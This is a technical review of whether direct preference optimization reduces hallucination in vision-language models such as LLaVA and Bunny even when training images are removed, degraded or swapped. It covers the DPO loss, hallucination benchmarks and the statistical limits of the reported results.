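# Evidence that multimodal DPO gains survive removing or swapping the image

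## How preference training works in vision-language models and how the image can be taken out

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text as output. VLMs describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. They also describe things that are not in the picture, an error known as hallucination. One common remedy is preference training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method for this.

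In some experiments, vision-language models get about the same test scores after preference training even when researchers delete, degrade or swap the training images. This calls into question the natural assumption that such training ties a model's answers more closely to the image. How strongly it does so depends on what the training loss compares, where the answer pairs come from, how the tests count hallucinations, and how the researchers changed the images.

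### The model and the parts that training changes

Most VLMs have three parts, as described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector, sometimes a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model receives the mapped vectors ("visual tokens") along with the words of the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

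LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model used throughout this literature, joins the CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna-7B language model. It was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples before seeing any preference data. DPO therefore starts from a model that can already use images, even if the preference stage contains none.

DPO is often run with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, usually inside the language model. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA with rank 64, while *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the full model. Where the encoder stays frozen, preference training can change only how the language model uses what the encoder extracts from a picture.

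### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method for text-only models, as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older procedure first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For an image $m$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, the objective is

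$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(m,q,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,q)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

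This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a normalizing term $Z(m,q)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q).$$

$Z$ sums over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that a judge picks one answer over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair share the same image and question, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

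$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right)\right].$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected answer is $y_l$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over all pairs in the dataset. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

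Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an *implicit reward*, which is $\beta$ times the log of the trained model's probability of that answer divided by the reference model's. The *reward margin* is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. *Response-pair DPO* is the standard multimodal form above, which compares two answers to the same image and question. *PEA-DPO* (2026) and *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) still start from this loss, though the second also allows an extra text description of the image in the input.

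Take a photograph of an empty kitchen and two descriptions of it, with invented numbers. The chosen description mentions a table, chairs and an oven. The rejected one adds a man at the stove. Suppose the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −42 and −38, so the false description starts out as the likelier one. At the first step the trained model equals the reference, both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training the log-probabilities are −36 and −50. With $\beta = 0.1$:

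- implicit reward of the chosen answer: 0.1 × (−36 + 42) = 0.6
- implicit reward of the rejected answer: 0.1 × (−50 + 38) = −1.2
- reward margin: 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8
- loss: −log σ(1.8) = 0.153

The gap between the two log-probabilities has moved by 18. This is a realistic amount, since Xie and colleagues measured a shift of 18.54 between accurate and hallucinated answers after ordinary DPO. The pair also has less effect on the weights now, because its gradient is multiplied by σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 to 0.14 as the margin grows. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence.

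The loss constrains only the difference. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −47 and −61, the margin would still be 1.8, even though the true description would be less likely than before training. Wang and colleagues report that this drop often happens in multimodal DPO. The loss also doesn't depend on why the margin grew. A model could reach 1.8 by using the image to detect whether a man is at the stove, or by lowering the probability of people in kitchen descriptions generally.

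### Where the pairs come from

Yang and colleagues sort the datasets by where the two answers come from. Some teams start with a correct answer and add errors to make the rejected one. Others let the model answer and have a person or a stronger model correct the mistakes. A third group takes both answers from the model being trained and has a stronger model pick the one with fewer hallucinations. Yang and colleagues criticize the first method because the model would not have made the added errors itself.

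In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the VLFeedback dataset from about 80,000 instructions. For each instruction, they collected answers from four models drawn from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. They averaged the three grades, made a preference pair from every two answers to the same instruction whose averages differed, and trained on the pairs with DPO. GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 83.1% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

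Faithfulness to the image is therefore only a third of the label, and an answer can win because it is more helpful or more complete. The two answers also usually come from different models, which phrase things differently and vary widely in quality. GPT-4V's answers averaged 4.70, and the weakest model's averaged 2.34. A model could therefore learn from cues in the text, but crude cues did not reproduce the benefit. When Li and colleagues always marked the longest answer as chosen, the score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, fell from the base model's 2.89 to 2.59. Always choosing GPT-4V's answer gave 2.81, and the real grades gave 3.02. These results show that the labels matter, but all the runs kept their images, so they don't show whether the images matter.

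*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a much smaller dataset with more closely matched pairs. People rewrote only the hallucinated segments of about 1,400 model answers, an average of 2.65 per answer. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. Because the two share most of their wording, they differ little in style, which was the purpose. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

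Newer datasets draw on stronger models. *MM-RLHF* (2025), for instance, used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. In both VLFeedback and RLHF-V, the judge or corrector could see the image, so the chosen answers generally fit the original images better than the rejected ones, even if the images are later removed.

### How the tests score hallucination

In this field, hallucination means text that does not match the image, such as a mention of an absent object, a wrong colour or a miscount. Most of the evidence comes from three tests, which measure hallucination differently.

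*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced **MMHal-Bench**. It has 96 questions, each about one image, in eight types such as counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that are not there. The designers picked questions that made an early LLaVA model hallucinate. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and the *hallucination rate* is the share of answers graded below 3. The original grader compares each answer with a list of object names and a human-written reference answer, without receiving the image.

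Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments of hallucination in 94% of cases for two models. Yu and colleagues judged GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations on this test because the text annotations are incomplete, so they used human raters to measure the hallucination rate. The test's designers also warn that short or evasive answers can earn high grades.

**Object HalBench** checks detailed image descriptions against the objects that annotators labelled in COCO, a large photograph collection. Its measure is CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) and which has two versions:

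$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{answers with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

The false kitchen description mentions four objects, one of which is not in the image. CHAIR$_i$ counts this as one error in four mentions, while CHAIR$_s$ counts the whole description as a failure. The usual protocol, from Yu and colleagues, words the request in eight ways, and later studies run it on 300 items. CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. A model can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, since it then has fewer chances to be wrong.

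**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) partly closes the loophole. Its generative part pairs each of 1,004 images with the same request, "Describe this image." Software extracts the nouns from the answer, keeps those in the benchmark's object vocabulary, and compares them with the image's annotated contents. The main scores are CHAIR, here the average share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image; *coverage*, the share of annotated objects that the answer mentions; and a hallucination rate, the share of answers that mention at least one absent object. A further score, Cog, counts only absent objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely to be imagined. The grading uses no language model.

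When Yang and colleagues applied their variant of DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AMBER hallucination rate fell from 34.7% to 11.6%, but coverage also fell, from 51.6% to 47.9%. They describe the trained models as slightly conservative, avoiding uncertain assertions. Such caution lowers hallucination scores, and a model might learn it from text alone.

The tests also differ in how small a difference they can detect. If answers are treated as independent, a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions and about 3 points on 300 Object HalBench items. On AMBER, a rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions can be somewhat more precise, but small gaps on MMHal-Bench are still weak evidence of a real difference.

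### Three ways to take the image out

*No-image training* deletes the image from each preference pair or replaces it with a blank one. *Degraded-image training* blurs, pixelates, edits or adds noise to the image. *Swapped-image training* gives each pair an image from another example. In all three, the question, the two answers and the label stay the same.

| Change to the training image | What the model still receives | What it loses |
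|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Question and answers | All visual content, and the usual input format |
| Blank | Question, answers and visual tokens | All visual content |
| Blurred, pixelated or noised | The usual format, often with colours and layout | Fine detail, such as small objects and lettering |
| Edited | Most of the scene | Whatever the edit removed or changed |
| Swapped | A natural photograph in the usual format | The match between picture and text |

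Deleting the image ensures that no visual information can reach the loss, which then contains only $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)$. But it also removes the visual tokens, so the model trains on a kind of input that it will not receive at test time. If the gain disappears, the missing content or the changed format could explain it. A blank image keeps the format but is itself an unusual input.

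Swapping the image for another photograph keeps the format and natural image statistics but breaks the match with the text. The new image can contradict the text, so the chosen answer may be just as false as the rejected one. For example, the model might learn to favour a careful description of a kitchen while receiving a photograph of a bus. A gain that survives the swap is strong evidence that the match was unnecessary. If the gain vanishes, the result is harder to interpret, because the contradictory examples could themselves do damage. Swaps within a narrow dataset are also imperfect, since the description of one street scene may fit another fairly well.

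The effect of degrading an image depends on how much it is degraded. Light blur may leave every fact in the answers visible, but Yu and colleagues point out that even ordinary cropping can create a mismatch by removing an object that the text mentions. When they allowed random cropping in training, the share of hallucinated answers on their human-rated test rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, about six more answers out of 146, and accuracy on VQAv2, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. Their recipe included supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, so the harm may not have come from the preference stage.

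Some methods use altered images as negative examples alongside the originals, whereas degraded-image training replaces the originals with them. Yang and colleagues, for example, mask 30% of an image's pixels and train the model to give the correct answer a higher implicit reward with the intact image than with the masked one.

### Altering training or altering the test

Every experiment on this question changes the images in training, at test time, or both. After no-image preference training, a model is normally still tested with images, using the encoder and connector it already had. Its score indicates whether the preference stage needed images. Removing the images at test time instead gives a *blind score*, which indicates how much the test questions depend on them.

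A model can make a real improvement on a sound test that requires looking at images, even if its training taught it nothing about reading them. For example, training without images might make a model mention fewer doubtful objects, which would improve its CHAIR score.

The *retained gain* makes experiments with different scales easier to compare. It is the improvement over the base model after altered-image training, divided by the improvement after normal training.

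$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

$S$ is the test score. The formula gives 1 if altering the images did not reduce the gain, 0 if it eliminated the gain, and a negative value if the model ended up worse than it began. It also works for scores where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

The ratio becomes unstable when normal training produces only a small gain, which is common. Silkie's rise from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench amounts to about 12.5 grade points over 96 questions. If three answers each moved by two grades, the retained gain would shift by almost half. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHal-Bench score from 2.19 to 2.14, which leaves no gain to retain.

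## Preference training with images removed, degraded or swapped

The claim that multimodal DPO works about as well without images rests mainly on one experiment. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without, and the two versions got similar scores on MMHal-Bench. In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), Luo, Cao and colleagues trained a different model on blurred, pixelated and edited images, and it scored nearly as well as when trained on clean ones. But normal DPO had barely improved the scores in either experiment, so there was very little gain for the altered training to lose.

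### Deleting the images

Wang and colleagues used Bunny-v1.0-3B, which joins the SigLIP image encoder to the Phi-2 language model. They trained it on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie data, making three passes in batches of 32 (about 940 updates) with $\beta$ set to 0.1. For the no-image run, they deleted every image instead of substituting a blank one.

Wang and colleagues report that Bunny scored as well after preference training without visual tokens as after normal preference training, or slightly better. The model had already learned from 2 million image-text pairs and 695,000 instruction examples, and the short text-only stage apparently did little harm.

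Wang and colleagues show the no-image result as a bar in a chart and describe it in words, but they don't give the score as a number in the paper's text or on their project page. The retained gain can therefore only be estimated, at roughly 1 or perhaps a little higher. Their full results for normal DPO show that there was little gain to retain.

| Measure | Bunny, base | Bunny, normal DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, base | LLaVA-1.5-7B, normal DPO |
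|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score (higher is better) | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ (%) | 43.0 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Object HalBench CHAIR$_i$ (%) | 8.9 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| AMBER hallucination rate (%) | 64.9 | 58.9 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| AMBER coverage (%, higher is better) | 75.6 | 74.1 | 51.8 | 55.1 |

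Bunny's average grade on MMHal-Bench rose by 0.17, a total of 16 grade points out of a possible 576 over 96 questions. The number of hallucinated answers fell from 56 to 54. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions containing a hallucinated object rose by about four in 300, although hallucinated objects became a smaller share of all objects mentioned.

The clearest improvement was on AMBER, where about 60 fewer of the 1,004 descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. That difference is nearly three standard errors if the two models' answers are treated as independent samples. Wang and colleagues report the no-image comparison only for MMHal-Bench, though a no-image score on AMBER would have been far more informative.

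After normal DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse on MMHal-Bench, with seven more hallucinated answers, but better on Object HalBench, with about 17 fewer hallucinated descriptions. Wang and colleagues don't report a run without images for this model, so we can't tell whether the Object HalBench gain depends on the images.

### How much 96 questions can show

When two models answer the same $n$ questions, the difference between their average grades has a standard error of

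$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the grades and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' grades from question to question. Wang and colleagues do not report $s$. On a scale from 0 to 6, a standard deviation of 2 is a reasonable guess, and with an average near 2.1 it cannot exceed about 2.9. Two versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so $\rho$ is probably well above zero.

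| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the difference | Bunny's gain of 0.17, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

None of these reaches the usual threshold of about two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the effect of normal DPO runs from −0.23 to 0.57, so the result is consistent with a modest improvement, no effect or a slight decline.

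The comparison between normal and no-image training has the same margin of error. If training without images had had no effect, the expected score would have been 2.11, only 0.17 below normal DPO, and sampling error could easily have hidden that gap. A test would need about 2,200 questions to distinguish a fully retained gain of this size from a half-retained one at two standard errors, again assuming a correlation of 0.5.

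The true uncertainty is larger still, because the formula leaves out the randomness of the training run and of the grader. MMHal-Bench scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B before any preference training suggest how much the set-up matters. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o as the grader, reports 1.90. *PEA-DPO* reports 2.11, Wang and colleagues report 2.19, and *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.78. This range is about five times Bunny's gain, so it makes no sense to compare a no-image score from one paper with a normal DPO score from another.

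Similar scores with and without images could mean that DPO taught Bunny something useful without any contribution from the images, or that DPO on these pairs did little for MMHal-Bench either way. The first reading is plausible in theory. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* that the question alone can favour one answer over the other, so the DPO loss can fall without any visual information. But a lower loss does not guarantee a better test score, and the overall MMHal-Bench scores cannot distinguish between the two readings.

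### Which answers improved

The breakdown by question type helps a little. MMHal-Bench has eight types with 12 questions each, and Wang and colleagues report Bunny's average grade for each type. Multiplying each average by 12 gives the total grade points for that type, out of a maximum of 72.

| Question type | Base | Normal DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 27 | 51 | +24 |
| Adversarial (false premise) | 10 | 18 | +8 |
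| Counting | 28 | 30 | +2 |
| Spatial relation | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Holistic description | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Other | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Object attribute | 47 | 39 | −8 |
| Comparison | 26 | 17 | −9 |
| All 96 questions | 203 | 219 | +16 |

The dozen environment questions account for more than the entire headline gain. On the other 84 questions, the total fell by 8 points and the average grade fell from 2.10 to 2.00. The jump on environment questions is probably not just luck, because Bunny's score on them rose by nearly the same amount, from 27 to 49, when Wang and colleagues trained it with their modified loss.

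The paper gives no such breakdown for the no-image model. If that model's environment total also rose to about 50, that would be decent evidence that DPO had taught it something that did not require the images. If its points came from other types, the match between the two overall scores would look more like a coincidence.

They also suggest that DPO may make a model more inclined to ignore the image, and illustrate this with the DPO-trained Bunny accepting a false premise about a picture. But in the breakdown, Bunny's total on the 12 adversarial questions, which contain such premises, rose from 10 to 18 out of 72 after DPO. That score is still poor, and an 8-point gain over 12 questions is weak evidence of improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that DPO made Bunny worse at noticing false premises.

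### Adding more preference data

Wang and colleagues also trained Bunny on different numbers of pairs. Its MMHal-Bench results improved with more data under their modified loss, but not under normal DPO. They conclude that more data cannot fix DPO's neglect of the image.

The flat curve fits that explanation, but it would also be flat if the model picked up the general style of the preferred answers early and then had little more to learn from similar pairs. Each point is a score on the same 96 questions, so a slow improvement of a tenth of a grade would not show up.

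Results from the full Silkie data cast doubt on whether the flat curve is a general property of DPO. In reference figures collected by Wang and colleagues, Qwen-VL-Chat trained on that data improved only slightly on MMHal-Bench, but its CHAIR$_s$ on Object HalBench fell from 36.0% to 25.3%. The model, training set-up and mix of instructions all differ from the Bunny experiment, so the larger dataset may not explain the different result. Still, normal DPO on this kind of data can produce a sizeable gain on a test other than MMHal-Bench, though it is unknown whether the images contributed to that gain.

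*DA-DPO* (2026) attributes weak DPO results to overfitting, in which the model spends too much of its training on pairs that are already easy to tell apart. Weighting pairs by difficulty improved on standard DPO on most benchmarks, including when the training data was the human-annotated LLaVA-RLHF set. This explanation is compatible with the idea that DPO neglects images, since the easy pairs may be the ones a model can tell apart from the text. But it also means that a weak DPO result doesn't by itself show that the model ignored the images.

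### Degrading the images

Luo and colleagues tested their models on their own benchmark, ViLP, which makes it hard to score well by guessing from the text. It has 300 questions with three images each. One image matches the answer suggested by the wording, and the other two require different answers. A question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel. Most such pictures did not already exist, so they made them with image generators.

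The main score is the percentage of correct answers on the 600 items with unexpected answers. In one of the test's two versions, each question follows a *distractor fact*, a statement that hints at the expected answer. Models must answer in one word, which software checks against a list of accepted synonyms and plurals, so no language model is needed as a grader. People got more than 98% right in both versions. Given only the text, GPT-4o got none of the 600 items right with the distractor facts and one right without them.

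A model can raise its ViLP score by following instructions better, but not by becoming more cautious, which can raise its score on CHAIR. Cambrian-8B scored only 8.67% with the distractor facts because it broke the one-word rule in 62% of cases. Its score rose to 47.92% when Luo and colleagues gave credit for longer answers that were correct in context. A small gain on ViLP after preference training therefore may not come from better use of the image.

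Luo and colleagues generated their training data with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Starting from photographs in existing datasets, the model wrote instructions for image generators and editors, then wrote questions about the resulting images. It also generated the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers call ordinary DPO on these answer pairs Text-DPO, to distinguish it from their own method, Image-DPO, which compares images instead of answers.

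They then repeated Text-DPO with corrupted images to test whether Image-DPO worked only because its training data contained such images. They kept the questions, answers and labels the same but corrupted each image with the methods used for Image-DPO (semantic editing, Gaussian blur and pixelation). This run was a side check, but it is also the closest thing to a replication of the Bunny result.

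| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP with distractor facts | ViLP without facts | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.67% (178 of 600) | 37.67% (226 of 600) | 31.1 |
| Text-DPO, clean images | 31.34% (188) | 37.83% (227) | not reported |
| Text-DPO, corrupted images | 31% (186) | 37.5% (225) | 30.3 |

With the distractor facts, normal training gained ten items and corrupted-image training gained eight, for a retained gain of 0.8. Without the facts, normal training gained one item and corrupted-image training lost one, for a retained gain of −1. The −1 is almost meaningless because it comes from a difference of two answers out of 600.

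Even the gain of ten items is small compared with the sampling error. If the items are independent, the standard error is about 11 for the number of correct answers and about 16 for the difference between two independent scores. The comparison could be more precise because the models answered the same items, but a net gain of ten would reach two standard errors only if training changed no more than 25 of the 600 answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Luo and colleagues do not report how many changed. The two test items for each question also share their wording, so the test contains somewhat less information than 600 separate questions.

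MM-Vet, a test of general visual reasoning, provides weak evidence in the other direction, with a score 0.8 points below the base model's after training with corrupted images. There is no MM-Vet score for Text-DPO with clean images, so the drop could come from the corruption or from Text-DPO itself. The drop is also small compared with the spread among other preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Context Blindness in DPO*, which scored between 25.7 and 33.4, while the base model scored 31.0.

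Models that other teams trained in broadly similar ways, with intact images, also made little progress on ViLP. In the version with distractor facts, a model trained on the RLHF-V data scored 29.50%, one fewer correct answer than the base model. A model trained with SIMA, a self-improvement method, had 11 fewer correct answers than the base model, and one trained with HA-DPO, an earlier DPO method against hallucination, had 20 more. Differences in data and recipe affected scores far more than the choice between clean and corrupted images, which made a two-item difference.

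The experiment also does not establish how much visual information the corruption removed. When Luo and colleagues blurred and pixelated the test images, scores on the unexpected answers dropped quickly as the distortion increased, so these changes can destroy relevant detail. But an edited image may keep most of the scene. The result shows that Text-DPO did not need pristine images to produce its very small gain, but not that it could have produced the gain without any images.

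### Larger gains that nobody has tested without images

Other studies report much larger gains from normal DPO, including on more capable Qwen-VL models. These would be a better test of whether gains survive removing or degrading the image, but the studies do not report such runs.

| Study | Model | Test | Base | Normal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench score | 2.78 | 3.29 |
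| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMHal-Bench score | 4.61 | 4.92 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench score | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, answers with hallucinations | 51.4% | 26.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Object HalBench, answers with hallucinations | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| *Context Blindness in DPO* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, answers with hallucinations | 52.7% | 27.4% |
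| *Context Blindness in DPO* | Qwen2-VL-2B | Object HalBench, answers with hallucinations | 16.1% | 6.0% |

Li, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Bunny on the RLHF-V data. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA's hallucinated answers fell from 49 to 36, while Bunny's fell from 56 to 54. *PEA-DPO* reports a comparable improvement, from 2.11 to 2.81, with a modified loss that still compares two answers to the same image.

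The Object HalBench results would be the most useful to check. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DPO cut the hallucination rate by about 25 percentage points. If training without images kept only half of that gain, the two versions would differ by about 12 points. On the usual 300 items, that is more than three standard errors, even if the two models' answers are treated as independent. An experiment like the Bunny one, using this data and this test, could therefore show clearly whether the gain survives without images.

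The result is hard to predict. RLHF-V's closely matched answers offer fewer stylistic cues than Silkie's, so the image might matter more. But the human correctors removed or changed doubtful claims, and a model might learn from the text alone to make fewer such claims.

Some detailed results look like increased caution. When Liu and colleagues applied DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 7.1% to 3.7% on AMBER, but coverage also fell, from 50.0% to 48.9%. The F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage, barely moved, from 65.01 to 64.86. On Object HalBench, the corresponding F1 score went from 72.40 to 71.95 even though the hallucination rate almost halved. If the model had become better at recognizing what was in the images, its F1 scores would normally have improved too.

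The Qwen results are also less uniform than they appear in the table. After normal DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse on two other hallucination tests, HallusionBench and POPE, and its gain of 0.31 on MMHal-Bench is less than two standard errors under most reasonable assumptions. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the AMBER hallucination rate rose from 35.5% to 39.9% while the Object HalBench rate fell. A no-image experiment on these models could therefore lead to different conclusions depending on the test.

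### Missing experiments and contrary results

Searches of the preprint literature found no ordinary DPO run with swapped images and no second run without images. Researchers have swapped images in reinforcement learning, which is a different training method.

Several DPO papers use altered or unrelated images in ways that resemble these controls. Wang and colleagues tried random images as negative examples, alongside the originals. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) describes experiments in which Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about noised images, and those answers become the rejected ones. In neither case does the altered image replace the original throughout training, so the results cannot be used to calculate a retained gain.

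A few findings suggest that the input matters more than the Bunny result implies. One comes from *Context Blindness in DPO*, which tests a version of DPO that adds a correct text description of the image to the input. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this method reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with hallucinations from 16.1% to 2.5%. When the descriptions were randomly masked during training, the rate was 9.6% with a masking probability of 0.3 and 13.0% with a probability of 0.5. By the same formula as for images, the retained gain was 0.48 and 0.23, respectively.

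Ordinary DPO, with no descriptions, reached 6.0%, a retained gain of 0.74. Damaging the descriptions was therefore worse than leaving them out. Something similar could happen with images, so a poor result from degraded-image training would not prove that the model needed the missing detail.

The same experiments also show that an input can improve the outcome of DPO even if the trained model's preferences hardly respond to it. Training with the descriptions gave clearly better results than training without them, but removing them after training barely changed how strongly the model preferred the chosen answer.

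The evidence for images is more indirect. *CHiP* (2025) reports that standard DPO on LLaVA led to fewer hallucinations when the image encoder was trained with the rest of the model than when it was frozen. The encoder receives no training signal without images, so this benefit, if real, could not survive their removal. However, training the encoder also gives the model more parameters to adjust, and the comparison does not show what the encoder learned. Most DPO experiments, including many with small gains, freeze the encoder.

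*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on models built from SigLIP2 encoders and Qwen2.5 language models. It concludes that preference-based training improves vision more. That would be hard to explain if DPO used nothing from the images, but both methods had images, so the comparison does not isolate their contribution. The harm that Yu and colleagues saw from random cropping also suggests that DPO uses the images, though it may have arisen in the supervised part of their training.

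*Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026) tested whether a DPO-trained model for satellite-type imagery still uses its images. Two annotators judged 120 outputs for 30 image patches, without knowing whether the model had received the image. The rate of physically plausible answers was 0.893 with the images and 0.321 without them, both before and after DPO. By this measure, DPO did not change the model's use of images. The sample was small, and the experimenters removed the images only at test time, so the results don't show whether DPO needed them during training.

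### The direct results compared

| Study | Model | Training data | Change to images | Test | Gain from normal DPO | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bunny-v1.0-3B | 10,000 Silkie pairs | Deleted | MMHal-Bench, 96 questions | 0.17 grades | About 1 or slightly more, no exact figure |
| Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pairs generated by the model | Edited, blurred or pixelated | ViLP with distractor facts, 600 items | 10 items | 0.8 |
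| Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same | Same | ViLP without facts, 600 items | 1 item | −1 |
| Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same | Same | MM-Vet | Not reported | Cannot be calculated; 0.8 points below base |

The two high values in the last column agree even though they come from different teams, models, datasets and tests, which makes them somewhat more credible. But each is a ratio of two small differences, and neither experiment could reliably have detected a complete loss of the gain. The ViLP rows also come from a single pair of training runs, so they are not independent replications.

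There is no sign that clean images added much to DPO's gains in the experiments with Silkie pairs on Bunny and self-generated pairs on LLaVA. Only one of the two experiments removed the images completely, and both models are small and far behind current systems. No one has reported testing whether DPO can halve a hallucination rate without images. The effect is plausible, but it has been directly demonstrated only once, and its size is essentially unmeasured.

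## What the loss can fit when both answers share one image

A model can lower the DPO loss by using the image or by learning which kinds of answers tend to be preferred. The second could explain why Wang and colleagues got similar scores with and without training images. Zhang and colleagues, who train VLMs to read pathology slides, use short algebra to separate the two kinds of learning.

### Splitting the implicit reward

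Let $\hat r(m,q,y)$ be the implicit reward of answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $m$. It is the sum of two parts:

$$\hat r(m,q,y) = t(q,y) + v(m,q,y).$$

The text part, $t$, depends only on the question and the answer. The image part, $v$, is whatever remains. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's gives the reward margin:

$$\text{margin} = \underbrace{t(q,y_w) - t(q,y_l)}_{\text{text gap}} + \underbrace{v(m,q,y_w) - v(m,q,y_l)}_{\text{image gap}}.$$

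The text gap stays in the margin because the two answers are different texts, and only a quantity that both answers share cancels. Rafailov and colleagues proved more generally that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model. An image can therefore affect the loss only by changing the two rewards by different amounts. If the comparison kept the answer fixed and changed the image, $t$ would appear on both sides and cancel.

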